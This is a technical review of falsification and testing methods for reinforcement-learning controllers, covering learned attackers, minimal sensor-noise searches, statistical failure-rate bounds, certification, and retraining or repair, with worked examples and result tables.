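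The attacker needs a reward at every step, but the STL robustness value of an "always" requirement is the lowest margin over the whole run. Akazaki and colleagues replace this minimum with a smooth approximation, −log Σ e^(−ρₖ), where ρₖ is the margin at step k. The lowest margins dominate the sum. Minimizing the approximation means maximizing the sum, so they give the attacker a reward of e^(−ρₖ) − 1 at each step. This reward is negative while the system is safe, zero at the boundary and positive during a violation.

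The approximation can give a safe run a higher reward than a run with a violation. Ten steps with a margin of 0.1 earn −0.95 in total, while nine steps with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of −0.5 earn −5.04. If the margins are expressed in units ten times smaller, the totals become −6.3 and about 138, so the run with the violation earns more. Unlike CMA-ES, this attacker is therefore sensitive to the units of the requirement. The program checks every run for a violation, so it will still detect violations in runs that earned a low reward.

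Akazaki and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on nine requirements, with 20 searches of up to 200 runs for each. One of the two had the highest success rate on six requirements. For a plain speed limit, their better algorithm, a form of Q-learning, succeeded in every search, with a median of 63 runs, while two standard optimisers, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, never succeeded. The cross-entropy method was best on two other requirements. On one of these, which concerns how long the vehicle stays in first gear, it succeeded in 85 per cent of searches and Q-learning in 10 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to the requirement's use of quantities that take only discrete values, which provide little gradual feedback. Q-learning also tended to choose extreme inputs.

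Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an attacker to drive a car in front of other cars, which follow fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. The attacker receives 346 numbers from laser distance sensors and controls its own steering and acceleration. It succeeds only if it causes an accident among the other cars while staying safe itself. Without the second condition, it could ram them, which would reveal little about their controllers. It receives one reward for success and a different one for failure at the end of a run, plus smaller rewards along the way for moving forward and driving fast.

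In 1,000 runs on a multi-lane road, the trained attacker caused an average of 155 failures and the cross-entropy method caused 118. In a single-lane line of cars, the averages were 104 and 528. The trained attacker's runs took 7.2 seconds each and the cross-entropy method's took 2.2, so on the multi-lane road the trained attacker found about 1.3 failures per minute and the cross-entropy method about 3.2. Chang and colleagues describe the trained attacker as the more efficient method on that road, which is true per run but not per minute.

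Neither study tested a learned controller or used an attacker that chooses fixed parameters. An attacker choosing a fixed deviation would act only once, at the start, and so lose its main advantage, the ability to react. It could be more useful in the lower layer of a two-layer search, when the inputs vary over time. In Toyota's engine model, for example, the upper layer would set the sensor errors, while the attacker would control the pedal and have to learn within the lower layer's 100 simulations.

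### Planning a route to a failure

Robot motion planners can also search for failures. Usually, the planner simulates a short stretch, tries several disturbances from the state it reaches, and repeats this to grow a tree of diverging runs until one breaks the requirement. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) instead build a tree in which each point is a complete scene together with the run it produced. Each move changes the scene and updates the run, but the scene stays fixed while the car is driving. They call this meta-planning because the planner treats the controller, the car and its surroundings as one larger system to steer towards failure.

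The test system is a car that learned by reinforcement learning to follow a winding track past three round obstacles. The best version of the search usually picks the scene in its tree where the car came closest to a collision. In about one step in five, it instead generates a random scene and picks the most similar one in the tree, which keeps the search from getting stuck. It then shifts some obstacles in the chosen scene and simulates the result. The car can react only to obstacles its sensors detect, so the program keeps the old run up to the first changed sensor reading and simulates only the rest.

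The table gives averages over 20 searches on the longest of three tracks, where a control step is one decision by the controller.

| Method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning (best version) | 110 | 7,518 |

Meta-planning tested 54 per cent fewer scenes than random sampling, and each test was about 25 per cent shorter. The Bayesian search used its software's default settings, so tuning it might have brought its results closer to meta-planning's. On the shortest track, failures were easy to find, and random sampling needed fewer simulated steps than the genetic algorithm or the simplest forms of meta-planning.

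The shorter tests would also work for a local property, such as friction on one icy patch, as long as the car cannot sense the patch in advance. A change to mass or steering gain affects the car from its first movement, so the program would have to simulate the whole run again. Searching in small steps from the most dangerous setting found so far could help with any parameter, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of this.

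### The least sensor noise that causes a failure

All the methods above can miss a smaller harmful perturbation. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, found a case in which a program can prove that it has the smallest one. Their attacker adds noise to the sensor readings at each step, and the size of an attack is the largest noise it uses at any step. The controller must choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. From a given starting state, the search works as follows:

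1. For each action available in the current state, find the least noise that would make the controller choose it. The action it would choose anyway needs no noise.
2. Record each action as a branch of a tree, labelled with that noise.
3. Of all the branches not yet explored, simulate the one with the smallest label, and repeat the first two steps from the state it reaches.
4. Stop when a branch reaches an unsafe state. The largest label on the path to it is the minimum.

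Suppose a controller makes two decisions and, without noise, chooses left both times. At the first decision, 0.8 per cent noise makes it choose right. At the second, switching it from left to right takes 0.5 per cent noise if it first went left and 0.6 per cent if it first went right. Only two rights in a row cause a crash. The search first follows the branches that need no noise, then the one that needs 0.5 per cent, and finds them all safe. It then takes the 0.8 per cent branch, and from there the 0.6 per cent branch leads to the crash. The smallest noise level that can cause a crash is 0.8 per cent, because the search has already explored every path that needs less.

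The method is exact because noise can affect the machine only through the chosen action. Infinitely many false readings lead to the same action, such as a push to the left, so the program has to consider only a few next states. The simulator can remain a black box, but finding the least noise for each action requires a proof about the neural network, which is possible when the network is small. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes networks that Krish contributed for three of these tasks, with 129 to 512 neurons each.

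A short run also limits the number of paths to search. Cart-Pole has two actions, and Krish and colleagues stopped after 15 steps, so the tree has at most 32,768 complete paths. With 16 actions, as in one of their aircraft tasks, 15 steps would allow about 10¹⁸. The proof applies to one starting state and to runs up to the chosen length, and it determines the noise level to within 0.01 per cent, the tolerance of their calculation.

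The four test systems were Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an aircraft rejoining a formation. The researchers report that noise below 1 per cent of the sensor range can make the systems fail. The smallest noise that led to a collision was 0.63 per cent in collision avoidance, but 7.1 per cent in the formation task. Most of the unsafe paths in these two tasks needed noise in more than three-quarters of their steps. No single false reading caused a failure in any of the four systems.

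The exact minimum also shows how much more noise other attacks need. In a Cart-Pole test with a proven minimum of 1.6 per cent, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65 per cent. Two attacks that use simpler rules to choose when to interfere needed 13.2 and 14.7 per cent. Their designers wanted to disturb few steps, not to keep the noise small, but an engineer who relied on them would have thought the controller eight or nine times as tolerant as it was.

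To cover many possible encounters in collision avoidance, Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose encounters and ran the reliable exact search on each one. This two-layer search came close to the minimum after about 110 exact searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. It did not consistently find the 0.63 per cent case, which lies in a region where the values jump, and settled on one at 0.65 per cent.

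This result gives a guarantee for constant sensor error, which is a fixed parameter and a special case of varying noise. In the Cart-Pole test, no constant error clearly below 1.6 per cent can make the pole fall within 15 steps from that start. The method does not extend to mass or steering gain, because each of infinitely many possible values leads to a different next state, and the tree would need infinitely many branches. The same problem arises when the controller's actions are continuous. When the researchers replayed their attacks on a continuous version of the formation controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

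### Low reward and broken requirements

The studies of walking robots search for low reward, while the learned drivers and the exact noise search look for a broken requirement. These goals can lead to different results. In Walker2d, the reward at each time step is the robot's forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. If we ignore the penalty, a robot that walks at 2 metres per second for 1,000 steps receives 3,000. A changed body that makes it fall after walking normally for 500 steps lowers the total to 1,500, and one that makes it stand still for all 1,000 steps lowers it to 1,000. A search for low reward would therefore select the body that makes the robot stand still, although only the other body makes it fall.

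Averaging rewards hides rare failures, just as averaging STL robustness values does. If a changed body makes the robot fall immediately in one walk out of 50 and has no effect on the rest, the average reward drops by only 2 per cent, which would barely affect the search. The smallest body change that clearly lowers the average reward may therefore be much larger than the smallest one that can cause a fall.

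Reward is a better target for an attack when it closely tracks safety. This is probably why the trained attacker came so near the minimum in Cart-Pole, where a controller earns reward for keeping the pole up. In other tasks, a large loss of reward is hard to interpret. *Zero-One Attack* combines sensor noise with small timing errors in the controller's decisions, and reports 522 per cent more degradation than earlier attacks on a simulated running robot. That figure measures lost performance, not whether the robot broke any safety limit.

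Differential evolution can search for the smallest violating deviation if its score is changed. It only compares candidates in pairs, so it could use the two-layer search's suggested score, which ranks violations by distance and puts safe deviations last. For Walker2d, the requirement could be that the torso always stays above a certain height, and the search would use the lowest STL robustness value across each candidate's 50 walks instead of the average reward.

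## What an unsuccessful search shows

A search can end without a violation because the controller is safe or because the search didn't test the parameter changes that cause one. One of the three CMA-ES runs on Cart-Pole's classical controller missed violations that the other two found. A successful search can also miss closer violations, so if the nearest one found is at a distance of 0.16, the true minimum is at most 0.16 and may be smaller. Corso and colleagues discuss several ways to decide when testing is complete, and the simplest is to bound the failure rate with independent random runs.

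### Zero failures in 100 runs

Suppose a tester fixes one deviation, draws 100 starting states at random from the distribution expected in use, and sees no failures. If the controller fails in a share p of such runs, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. When p is 3 per cent, this chance is only 4.8 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

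p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3 per cent.

If N runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent, and about 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser here. With 100 clean runs, it only rules out failure rates above 13.6 per cent, while 3/N gives a bound of about 3 per cent.

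The same reasoning applies to safety margins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) uses it to check a robot's controller before and after reinforcement learning improves its performance. The test records the lowest safety margin, measured as STL robustness, in N independent runs. With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all possible runs will have that margin or a higher one. If the lowest margin in 100 CarRun simulations is 0.12, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of runs have a margin of 0.12 or more, but the remaining runs could include crashes.

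### From one setting to a whole range

Under Krasowski and colleagues' theorem, the tester can also draw a new deviation and a new starting state for each run. One hundred runs without a failure then limit the failure rate averaged over the whole range to about 3 per cent, but a low average does not rule out violating deviations. If every deviation causes failures from 1 per cent of starting states, every deviation is violating under the strict definition, yet 100 runs will still produce no failures 37 per cent of the time.

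The failures could also be concentrated near δ₀, where they matter most. When both parameter ranges have a scaled width of 1, a circle of radius 0.09 around δ₀ covers only 2.5 per cent of the area. One hundred runs without a crash can't rule out that every deviation in the circle, apart from δ₀ itself, makes the car crash.

A tester looking for the smallest violation should therefore sample only deviations closer to δ₀ than the nearest violation found. If that violation is 0.16 from δ₀, the tester can draw deviations uniformly from the circle of radius 0.16 around δ₀. Three hundred runs without a failure would bound the average failure rate inside the circle at 1 per cent. To bound the share of violating deviations, the tester would have to run the whole lower-layer search at each random deviation.

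Zhang and colleagues' random search of Toyota's fuel-control system was such a test. It tried 300 deviations for each controller and found no violations, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the lower layer would find violations in at most 1 per cent of the range. The CMA-ES searches also found none, but the same calculation does not apply to them.

### Runs chosen by an optimiser

The formula (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ applies only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. An optimiser uses earlier results to choose later runs, so neither condition holds. If 10 per cent of a range is unsafe, 100 random deviations would all miss the unsafe part 0.003 per cent of the time. If CMA-ES starts with six random deviations, all six miss it 53 per cent of the time. The search may then follow the margins into a safe part of the range where they are low but still positive. The other 94 deviations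 may be close together there and add little evidence about the rest of the range.

Falsification tools are fast because they sample selectively, but selective sampling also makes a search that finds no failures hard to interpret. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a basic difficulty for falsification. When the safety margin varies smoothly, an engineer may reasonably trust 10,000 directed runs more than 100 random ones, but cannot convert that trust into a failure rate without further assumptions.

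Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling, which weights each failure to correct for deliberately uneven sampling. The weight is the run's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose difficult conditions occur in 2 per cent of normal runs, but the tester samples them in 50 of 100 test runs. Each failure under those conditions has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If 20 of those 50 runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate in normal use is 20 × 0.04/100 = 0.8 per cent.

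This works well when the tester knows where most failures are. It is less helpful when no run fails, because the estimate is then zero however few runs the tester made. In the example, only 50 runs came from outside the corner, and if none of them failed, the failure rate there could still be nearly 6 per cent.

A simpler solution is to keep part of the simulation budget for a separate random test. After a search of 9,700 runs, the tester could make 300 independent runs, which would give a bound of 1 per cent if none failed. The tester can use the search results to choose the region for this test, such as the circle inside the nearest violation, as long as they draw the new runs independently.

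### Spreading tests evenly

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) report in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward is a poor guide for testing a well-trained controller. Such a controller earns high rewards almost everywhere, so reward gives little indication of where it might fail. In their Cart-Pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500. In Lunar Lander, reward is misleading because some safe starts near the middle of the range earn low rewards, which draw the search toward them. Mountain Car is an exception because low-reward starts surround the failures.

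STL robustness avoids part of this problem. In Cart-Pole, where the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, a run that reaches 11 degrees has a smaller margin than one that reaches 2, though both earn a reward of 500. But the margin can also be flat over a wide region, as it was for the PID controller where CMA-ES struggled.

Lin and colleagues' method, Priority Random Testing, uses neither reward nor margins. It spreads tests evenly and favours settings that a person would expect to be hard. It varies the initial configuration, such as the cart's starting position and speed, and leaves the physical parameters alone. It chooses each new test as follows:

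1. For each number in the configuration, find the value furthest from those already tested. If the range is 0 to 1 and the tested values are 0.3 and 0.8, the middle of the gap is 0.25 from either value, but the lower end is 0.3 away, so the method favours 0.
2. Start with the number that has the largest gap, and pick a value at or near that furthest point, with some randomness.
3. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values for that number, and repeat the process for the remaining numbers.

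The method tends to test the ends of each range first. This suits Cart-Pole, where a start far from the centre at high speed is hard to recover from. For Mountain Car, the researchers expected the hardest start to be at rest near the middle of the range, so they remapped the tests to begin there.

Each controller tested failed in fewer than 0.5 per cent of random tests. The table shows the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

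| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Priority Random Testing | Saving | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 87% | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 87% | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 80% | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 58% | 1,117 |

Priority Random Testing needed less than half as many tests as random testing in every task. In Mountain Car, a reward-guided tool called MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, but this count evidently excludes the 2,000 passing tests it runs beforehand. The failures in Mountain Car were some way from the middle, so the researchers' guess about the hardest start was slightly wrong. In Humanoid, Priority Random Testing's advantage over two of the other methods was not statistically significant.

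One hundred runs without a failure also establish little about a good controller. Based on the failure counts, 100 random tests would find no failures 80 per cent of the time in Cart-Pole and 95 per cent in Mountain Car.

Priority Random Testing doesn't give the 3/N bound either when it finds no failures, because each new test depends on the earlier ones. If the tests are evenly spread, finding no failures instead limits the radius of any circular unsafe region. Corso and colleagues define dispersion as the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. If the dispersion is 0.05 and every test is safe, no circular unsafe region can have a radius above 0.05, because it would contain a test.

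The method is biased toward the ends of the range, but the nominal parameters are usually near the middle, so a tester would have to change this bias to apply the method to deviations. One option is to test only settings closer to δ₀ than the nearest known violation.

### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

Lin and colleagues also mapped where controllers fail. For each of Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, they trained controllers with three algorithms and ran up to 100,000 tests on each controller. Many failures formed continuous clusters near the settings that the researchers had expected to be hard. Within a task, these clusters appeared in similar places for different training algorithms. Other failures were scattered points surrounded by safe tests, often far from the hard settings.

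Some of these points may be small blocks that the tests were too sparse to reveal. In Mountain Car, which has two starting values, 100,000 evenly spread tests are about 0.3 per cent of the range apart. In Cart-Pole, which has four, they are about 5.6 per cent apart, so a single failed test could be the only one in a failing region several per cent wide.

A search that follows the slope of the safety margin can find a block of unsafe deviations if the margin falls gradually towards it, but may have no slope to follow near an isolated unsafe point. Suppose a square unsafe region takes up 1 per cent of each of two parameter ranges, or 0.01 per cent of the area. If the margin starts to fall only at the region's edge, 100 random deviations have a 1 per cent chance of hitting the region. If the margin falls steadily across a surrounding square ten times as wide, they have a 63 per cent chance of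 hitting the slope, which CMA-ES can then follow. Without the slope, a 63 per cent chance of hitting the unsafe region would require about 10,000 random deviations.

Point-shaped failures can also make the reported minimum distance far too large. Suppose a large unsafe region starts 0.30 from δ₀ and a tiny one lies at 0.08. CMA-ES would probably find the large region, move to its edge nearest δ₀, and report a minimum distance of about 0.30. Settings slightly closer to δ₀ are safe, and their margins rise towards δ₀, so nothing directs the search to the closer failure.

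A machine's true parameters are unlikely to fall inside such a small region, but a machine whose parameters do will face the same danger every time it starts, because mass and steering gain stay fixed during a run. Lin and colleagues mapped failures over starting configurations, and failure regions over parameter deviations may have different shapes.

### Failure rates at chosen parameter settings

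*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a controller fails at specific parameter values. The procedure is meant as an acceptance test for companies that buy a controller but cannot see its code. A run fails if the controller does not complete its task or its total safety cost exceeds a limit, set at 100 in the main experiments. Counting both kinds of failure prevents a controller from appearing safe just because its runs end early.

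The test allows some failures. It calculates an exact upper limit on the true failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, from k failures in N independent runs, and certifies the controller only if this limit is at most 5 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, a single setting needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. Showing that the true rate is below 5 per cent takes more runs when the observed rate is closer to 5 per cent.

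In one experiment, GS and colleagues scaled the mass and friction of SafetyCar, a simulated car that drives to a goal, each by 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25. They ran 10,000 episodes at each of the nine combinations. Any of the nine resulting bounds could be wrong, so they divided the permitted 10 per cent chance of error by nine. Each bound therefore has a confidence of 98.9 per cent, and all nine hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

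The table gives the failure rates of a controller trained with PPO, an algorithm that ignores safety costs.

| Friction | Mass × 0.75 | Mass × 1.00 | Mass × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.75 | 19.3% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| × 1.00 | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| × 1.25 | 21.2% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

The controller fails about 20 per cent of the time at the nominal values. Its failure rate rises slightly with higher friction and falls slightly with lower friction, staying between 18 and 22 per cent across the changes. A search that tried 100 random starts would almost certainly find a failure at the nominal values, and also at 25 per cent extra friction. An engineer who saw only the second result might blame the friction. Testers should therefore measure the nominal failure rate before they blame a deviation.

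A controller trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which does take safety costs into account, failed much less often. Its observed failure rate was below 5 per cent at eight of the nine settings, but it didn't pass at any of them, because all the upper bounds were above 5 per cent. At the best setting, the observed rate was 4.59 per cent and the bound was 5.09 per cent. If the observed rates stayed the same, passing would take about 15,000 runs at that setting and nearly 70,000 at the nominal values, where the observed rate was 4.81 per cent. Failing this test doesn't show that the true rate is above 5 per cent.

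GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only when certification still looks possible. Checking after every run and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely, so the tester should plan the checks in advance and divide the permitted chance of error among them.

The nine certificates would also apply only to those nine settings, and friction scaled by 1.10 could behave differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers drew new physical parameters for every run, which measures the average failure rate over a range of parameters. Without sensor noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian controller passed at a randomisation level of 0.25, with a bound of 4.82 per cent, but failed at 0, 0.10 and 0.50. Since it failed at the two narrower levels, the pass at 0.25 was probably due in part to chance. The researchers also trained only one controller with each algorithm, so the results do not show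 how much they would vary between training runs.

### How often, or whether at all

A failure rate measures how often a machine with a particular mass and friction will fail in normal use, whereas the strict criterion concerns whether it can fail at all.

The rate is more useful for estimating repair costs or comparing two controllers that both fail occasionally. The strict criterion is better for a hazard that must never occur, or for a system whose starting state an opponent may choose.

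A strict search has no purpose when the controller already fails at δ₀, but an engineer can still look for the smallest deviation that raises the failure rate above a chosen level, such as 5 per cent for a controller whose nominal rate is 1 per cent. Testing 100 deviations with 10,000 runs each would take a million runs, but most clearly bad deviations need far fewer than 10,000. If the failure rate is 20 per cent, 100 runs produce about 20 failures, which is strong evidence that the rate is above 5 per cent.

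### Estimating the unsafe share of a region

Part-X, the method that Pedrielli and colleagues developed, uses directed sampling but also estimates how much of a region is unsafe. The region can cover initial states, fixed parameters or a finite description of an input signal. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate some settings in each part of the region, and fit a separate Gaussian process to the STL robustness values in that part.
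2. Use the model to calculate a lower and an upper limit on the robustness value throughout that part.
3. Classify the part as safe if even the lowest limit is above zero, and as violating if even the highest limit is below zero.
4. Divide any part that remains uncertain, and repeat the process until the budget runs out or the parts reach a minimum size.

Suppose the lower limit is the prediction minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the model's worst point in a part has a predicted margin of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the lower limit is about 0.04, so the program classifies the part as safe. If the standard deviation were 0.08, the limit would be about −0.04, and the program would collect more results or divide the part. Later samples can change these classifications.

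Part-X uses its local models to estimate the probability that the region contains a violation and the share of its volume that is unsafe. Using several models also helps when the safety margin changes suddenly, because a jump in one part of the region does not distort predictions elsewhere. Pedrielli and colleagues demonstrate the method on standard test functions and a simulated F-16 aircraft. They also propose using it to evaluate the tests that other falsification tools generate.

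Like the single Gaussian process in the steering example, Part-X could give a lower estimate of the minimum distance. Suppose the nearest confirmed violation is at 0.16, and Part-X has classified every part within 0.11 of δ₀ as safe. The minimum then probably lies between 0.11 and 0.16. The lower estimate would be wrong if the samples missed a failure at a single point within 0.11 of δ₀. Part-X also assumes that the same setting always gives the same result, but a lower-layer search with random starts may not.

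Random sampling cannot rule out a small share of exceptions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that this may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications and presents Lipschitz continuity as a way to cover the whole space. On a 20-by-20 grid of a two-parameter range, every deviation is within 0.035 of the centre of a square. If the worst-case margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a margin above 0.07 at every centre proves that the whole range is safe. As before, simulations of a black-box system can prove neither that limit of 2 nor the true worst-case margin at each centre. If the margin drops abruptly, the limit may be so large that no practical grid is fine enough.

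## Retraining and repairing controllers with the failures found

An engineer who has found a violating deviation can train the controller further under it, adjust the controller's weights directly, or leave the controller unchanged and watch for the deviation while the machine runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining and monitoring as uses for their results but tried neither. Researchers who have retrained or repaired controllers have mostly used failures caused by traffic, starting states or scene layout, not by physical parameters.

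### Training on randomised parameters

The usual way to make a controller tolerate parameter changes is domain randomisation, which draws new parameters δ from a chosen range for each training run and needs no search for failures. Training aims to maximise the average of J(π, δ) over the range, where J(π, δ) is the expected total reward of controller π under parameters δ.

A controller can have a high average return and still fail in a small part of the parameter range. Suppose one controller earns 100 in 99 per cent of the range but crashes and earns nothing in the other 1 per cent, while a second earns 95 everywhere. Their averages are 99 and 95, so training to maximise the average favours the controller that crashes. Robust reinforcement learning instead maximises the lowest J(π, δ) in the range, which is 0 for the first controller and 95 for the second, so it favours the second.

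Training on found failures is a compromise between the two. With even sampling, one run in 100 falls in the dangerous region. If the program takes half its runs from that region, the first controller's average drops to about 50 and the second controller has the higher average. The rest of the range then gets half as much training, so the controller may become worse there. Active domain randomization also samples unevenly, but it favours settings where the controller behaves unusually, whether or not it fails.

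### Alternating between search and training

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two driving controllers on failures that a falsification tool found during training. One controller brakes to avoid hitting the car ahead, and the other is an adaptive cruise control. Neither may collide or drive backwards. The method works as follows:

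1. Train the controller for 200,000 steps without a falsifier, because training converges more slowly if the failures come too early.
2. Hold the controller fixed and search for starting positions, starting speeds and acceleration patterns of the car ahead that lead to a violation.
3. Continue training in scenes picked at random from ten such results.
4. Search again after every ten training iterations, so that the scenes match the controller's current weaknesses.

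The search uses the cross-entropy method. Like CMA-ES, this draws candidates from a probability distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them. In each round, the program simulates a batch, keeps the few candidates with the lowest robustness values, and fits a new distribution p to them. Ideally, p would match a distribution q that concentrates on low robustness values. The program measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

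D(q, p) = ∫ q(ξ) log(q(ξ) / p(ξ)) dξ,

where ξ is a candidate. Since q is unknown, the program estimates the divergence from the candidates it kept and picks the p that makes it smallest.

For a Gaussian distribution, this means taking the mean and standard deviation of those candidates. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 metres per second squared in five runs, and the smallest gaps between the cars are 12, 9, 8, 3 and 1 metres respectively. If the program keeps the two most dangerous runs, with braking of 7 and 9, it draws the next batch from a Gaussian with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

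The car ahead always starts at least a safe braking distance away, so the controller has a chance to avoid a collision. Training on physical parameters needs a similar limit, to exclude settings that no controller could handle.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with two baselines. One trained controllers on highway traffic recorded by a drone in Germany, with no adversary. The other used a second learned controller to drive the car ahead and rewarded this second controller when the first did badly. They trained ten controllers with each method and tested them in 28,037 recorded scenes and the same number of random ones. The table shows how often the controllers collided.

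| Test | No adversary | Learned adversary | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, recorded traffic | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking, random traffic | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded traffic | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random traffic | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

In recorded traffic, the braking controllers trained with falsification averaged about four collisions each, compared with almost 1,290 for those trained without an adversary. Wang and colleagues explain that falsification does better than a learned adversary because the adversary is trained to lower the controller's reward, and low reward does not always mean danger. This doesn't fit the braking task, where the controller loses reward only if it collides or drives backwards. A likelier reason is that the robustness value measures how close a run came to a collision, whereas the learned adversary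 earned nothing for a near miss. The falsification tool also chose where the car ahead started, while the other methods used random positions.

Wang and colleagues left falsified scenes out of the tests because a controller is bound to do badly in them. The results are therefore good evidence of fewer collisions in ordinary traffic, but they don't show whether a new search would still find collisions easily.

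### Safer ships that reach their goal less often

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to train a simulated ship to give way under the international collision rules. The search controls a second ship, which must also obey the rules. Each training round adds new scenarios to a pool and removes the oldest.

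Three search methods, including CMA-ES, gave almost identical results. The baseline trained on random scenarios. Each method had ten training runs, followed by tests on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the pools.

| Result | Random scenarios: baseline | Random scenarios: falsification | Pool scenarios: baseline | Pool scenarios: falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a rule when it applied | 78% | 89–90% | 36% | 72–73% |
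| Broke a rule, as a share of all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42% | 13% |
| Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% | 26–31% | 26–31% |

In random scenarios, the ships trained with falsification obeyed the rules more reliably than the baseline. The share of scenarios with a violation fell only slightly, though, because these ships more often got into situations where a rule applied, in 33 to 38 per cent of scenarios compared with 21 per cent for the baseline. They also reached their goal much less often. Some of this loss may come from the training settings, which the researchers had tuned for the baseline. Still, a controller can avoid violations by achieving less, so anyone who retrains one should also measure its normal performance.

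The pool test favours the ships trained with falsification because its scenarios come from the pools they trained on. These ships still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the encounters where a rule applied.

### Training in rearranged kitchens

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) changes the starting positions of objects in Overcooked, a video game in which two characters cook and serve soup. An attack can make up to three changes, such as putting an onion on an empty counter. The game's rules of motion stay the same, so these changes are not deviations in parameters such as mass or friction.

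A controller may earn no reward in a badly disrupted kitchen, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore starts with supervised learning, which teaches the controller to act in the changed kitchens much as it did in the original. Reinforcement learning then continues in a mixture of the original kitchen, five arrangements from the attack and five random ones.

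In one of the six kitchens, controllers given only additional standard training scored 399.5 without an attack and 5.0 with one. After Boosted Adversarial Training, the scores were 459.7 and 196.3. A simpler baseline, reinforcement learning with varied starting arrangements, scored 391.7 and 90.8. Under attack, Boosted Adversarial Training did better than this baseline in four of the six kitchens, but the difference was clear in only two.

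That baseline used the same mixture of arrangements as the full method, so the comparison tests the rest of the training procedure, including the supervised stage. It doesn't show whether training on found failures works better than training on random changes, which a baseline with ten random arrangements would have tested. After retraining, the attack was still more harmful than random changes in every kitchen, so the controllers still had weaknesses that random testing would underestimate.

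### Repairing a controller while protecting what works

Further training changes all of a controller's behaviour, including the parts that were already safe. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, developed a repair method that checks for this damage at every step. It deals with failures from certain starting states, under fixed physical parameters:

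1. Divide the starting states into small regions. Use a verification program to find regions that are provably safe, and simulate 100 starts in each region to find failures.
2. Choose the failing region with the highest average robustness value, since it is probably the easiest to repair.
3. Add small random changes to the neural network's weights and calculate a score for the new controller.
4. Keep the new weights if the score improves, or sometimes if it gets slightly worse, but only if every sampled start in the protected regions is still safe. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times.
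5. Add any repaired regions to the protected ones and move on to the next failing region. At the end, run the verification program again.

This is a form of simulated annealing, and the program accepts fewer worse scores as the search goes on. The score is

(average ρ over the failing starts) + λ × (average log ρ over the protected starts),

where ρ is the STL robustness value and λ sets the weight of protection. The logarithm makes small margins very costly. If a protected start's margin falls from 1 to 0.1, its logarithm falls by 2.3, and a further fall to 0.01 costs another 2.3.

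Lu and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a range of distances from a pipe. They compared it with simulated annealing that had no protection.

| System | Method | Failing regions, before → after | Failing regions repaired | Proven regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | Unprotected | 896 → 166 | 730 (81%) | 9 of 141 |
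| Underwater vehicle | Protected | 896 → 166 | 730 (81%) | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Unprotected | 523 → 363 | 189 (36%) | 29 of 366 |
| Mountain Car | Protected | 523 → 410 | 123 (24%) | 0 |

For the underwater vehicle, protection had no downside. After unprotected repair, nine regions no longer passed verification. They may still be safe, because the number of failing regions fell by exactly the number repaired, which means the simulations found no failures in those nine.

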